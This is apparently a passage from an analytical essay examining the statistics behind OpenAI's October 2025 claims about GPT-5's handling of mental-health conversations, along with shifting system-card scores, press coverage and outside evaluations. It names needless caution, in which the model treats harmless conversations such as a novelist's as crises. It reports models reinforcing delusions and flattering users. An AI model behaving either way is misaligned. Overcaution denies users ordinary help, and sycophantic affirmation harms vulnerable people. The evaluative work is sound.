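The lack of confidence intervals matters most for the clinicians' ratings. The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, and OpenAI wrote that clinicians had reviewed "more than 1,800 model responses", so each sample apparently includes responses from every model compared. If the 677 responses on mental health were split evenly between two models and GPT-4o failed half the time, the 95% interval around the 39% reduction would be 26% to 50%. If GPT-4o instead failed a fifth of the time, the interval would be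 13% to 57%.

For self-harm, readers can't even tell how much of the 65% production figure is due to the improved model, because OpenAI attributed it to the model and "additional safeguards" together.

### Declines in the accompanying card

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions on 13 categories of disallowed content. Scores improved in 12 categories and on all four jailbreak tests, but the extremism score fell from 0.933 to 0.925. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, the hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52 and accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44. The announcement links to the card but doesn't mention any of these worse results.

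The rise in hallucinations is probably real. Treating the questions as independent gives an interval of roughly 0.8 to 5.2 percentage points for the increase. The change in extremism is so small that OpenAI would have needed about 8,000 prompts per model for it to be statistically significant. The card doesn't give the number of prompts, but sixteen days later OpenAI published new scores for the same two versions in its card for GPT-5.1. Converted to failure rates, some of the results changed a great deal:

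| Test | October card, August version to October version | November card, same two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 6.7% to 7.5% | 7.8% to 2.2% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% to 6.7% | 10.7% to 10.7% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% to 11.0% | 14.2% to 5.7% |
| Mental health | 72.7% to 7.4% | 74.9% to 5.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% to 2.4% | 31.2% to 1.4% |

The decline on extremism became a large improvement, and the gain on self-harm intent disappeared. The gains on mental health and emotional reliance remained, although the August version's failure rate on emotional reliance fell by 18 points between the two cards. In a later card, OpenAI warned that scores for older models "may vary slightly" from those at launch, but an 18-point change is not slight, and OpenAI did not explain it in the November card.

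The October documents also contain a smaller discrepancy. The announcement reports a rise from 77% to 91% on self-harm, which is a 61% drop in failures, but on the card's two self-harm tests failures fell by 47% and 44%.

Under the proposed standard, only a general safety claim has to come with the result that worsened most. OpenAI's claim was specifically about distress, so it could leave the decline on extremism to the card, especially since that decline looks like noise. The hallucination result is harder to judge. Someone in crisis might ask about an overdose or a helpline, and a wrong answer could be dangerous. But SimpleQA covers all kinds of facts and gives little indication of how the model handles such questions, so leaving that result to the card was defensible.

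Neither document reports the more important side effect, which is how often the model treats an ordinary conversation as a crisis. A novelist writing about suicide, for example, doesn't need a hotline number in every reply. OpenAI knew about this problem. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying two weeks before the announcement that restrictions made for mental health reasons had left ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He planned to relax them in most cases. Without a rate for needless caution, readers can't tell how much of the 65–80% came from making ChatGPT worse for those users.

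### How news outlets repeated the figures

Many outlets repeated the 65–80% reduction, but some changed the description of what was reduced. OpenAI had referred to responses that "do not fully comply with desired behavior". *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* (2025), on Investing.com, called them "inappropriate responses". *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, described them as responses that break "safety guidelines", though it did mention that the guidelines were internal.

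Other outlets emphasized the automated tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported the increase from 27% to 92% but omitted the warning that the tests were deliberately hard. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gave the compliance rates for all three areas and noted that they came from automated evaluations. The subheading of *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) presented the self-harm score as "crisis response accuracy" of 91%, which sounds like a success rate with real people in crisis.

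heise online's *ChatGPT* made two errors that a published failure rate might have prevented. It inferred from the 65–80% that more than 20% of responses still fell short. In fact, 20–35% of the former failures remained, and nobody outside OpenAI knew how many there had been. It also took the 27% and 92% to describe real conversations. To its credit, it asked why OpenAI had switched to GPT-4o for one of the comparisons.

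The prevalence figures made headlines, such as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week show severe mental distress* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* put the number of affected users at about three million, apparently by adding the three groups, although OpenAI had warned that they overlap.

Platformer was the most careful of these outlets. It kept the comparison with August, included the smaller reductions that clinicians found, and reported that the clinicians disagreed with one another on up to 29% of responses. It also expressed hope that OpenAI would publish updated data within a year on whether the harms had become less common.

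### The claim in the proposed form

For psychosis and mania, the headline would read as follows, with blanks for the numbers that OpenAI did not publish:

> In [number] real conversations between [dates] that showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with product safeguards in place, the 3 October version of GPT-5 Instant did not fully follow OpenAI's guidelines in [rate] of cases, compared with [rate] for the 15 August version.

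The next sentence would report the side effect: "The new version also treated [rate] of harmless conversations as a crisis, compared with [rate] before." OpenAI could then add that failures had fallen by 65% (interval [low] to [high]). Self-harm and emotional reliance would each need their own rates.

OpenAI could have completed most of a headline from the automated tests on the day:

> In an automated test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, [with or without] product safeguards, the 3 October version of GPT-5 Instant fell short of OpenAI's guidelines in 8% of cases, compared with 73% for the 15 August version.

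This is clearer than "65-80%", but the public would also have learned from it that ChatGPT had recently failed nearly three quarters of a mental health test. A company facing lawsuits might well want to keep that out of its first sentence, even with the warning about difficult cases.

The blanks for production traffic may stay empty. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations but gives no production failure rate. The company's follow-up claim in May had no baseline either. The model in the claim was also soon out of date. In November, GPT-5.1 Instant failed 11.7% of the time on the mental health test, about twice as often as the October version. In December, OpenAI reported a failure rate of 0.5% for GPT-5.2 Instant.

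### Outside tests

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports a good outside test of ChatGPT, but the researchers collected the answers on 28 and 29 August, before the October update. Clinicians rated answers to 79 psychotic prompts and 79 ordinary ones without knowing which version of ChatGPT had produced them. Psychotic prompts raised the odds of an inappropriate answer about 9-fold with the paid version of GPT-5, 14-fold with GPT-4o and 43-fold with the free version, though the intervals were wide and overlapped. Running the same prompts again in October would have directly tested OpenAI's claim.

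Kirgis and colleagues came closest to such a check. In early October they tested the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI offers developers as matching the one in ChatGPT. They used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, signs of mania and similar subjects, and another language model played the user for 20 turns. They compared the results with those of an earlier project that had used the same messages in mid-August. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing delusions was roughly ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back, but by October the balance had reversed.

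GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two rounds, which suggests that GPT-5 changed rather than the test. The timing fits the update of 3 October, though Kirgis and colleagues do not make that connection. The August round may also have used a slightly earlier version than OpenAI's comparator. Each round had only 14 conversations, and GPT-5 was the grader, so the result supports the direction of OpenAI's claim more than its size.

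The same team also ran tests on ChatGPT's own website, with human graders. Harmful behaviour, weighted by severity, was 69% lower for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of flattery per reply.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that MIT researchers found the new model "significantly improved" in simulated mental health crises. It still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots, although emotional reliance was the area where OpenAI claimed its largest improvement in production. The journalists may be describing *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), which ran GPT-5 and three other companies' models through 2,160 scenarios. About 37% of the graded responses made the simulated user's situation worse, but that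 figure pools all four models, and the study had no earlier version of GPT-5 for comparison.

Around the start of December, British clinicians reported worse results. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist played patients, including a suicidal teenager and a person with psychosis, and found that ChatGPT-5 "affirmed, enabled and failed to challenge" delusional beliefs, as Lawes reported for the broadcaster LBC. They used the free version, according to eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025). The conversations show that experts could still easily find serious failures, but a handful of role-plays with no older model for comparison can't contradict a 65% reduction.

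*DelusionEval* tests later models on the real conversations that Moore and colleagues had collected. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of responses, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o in a rerun. Adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation still raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts, from 30.0% to 41.1%. OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations in its October announcement, but it used its own prompts and its own definition of a failure.
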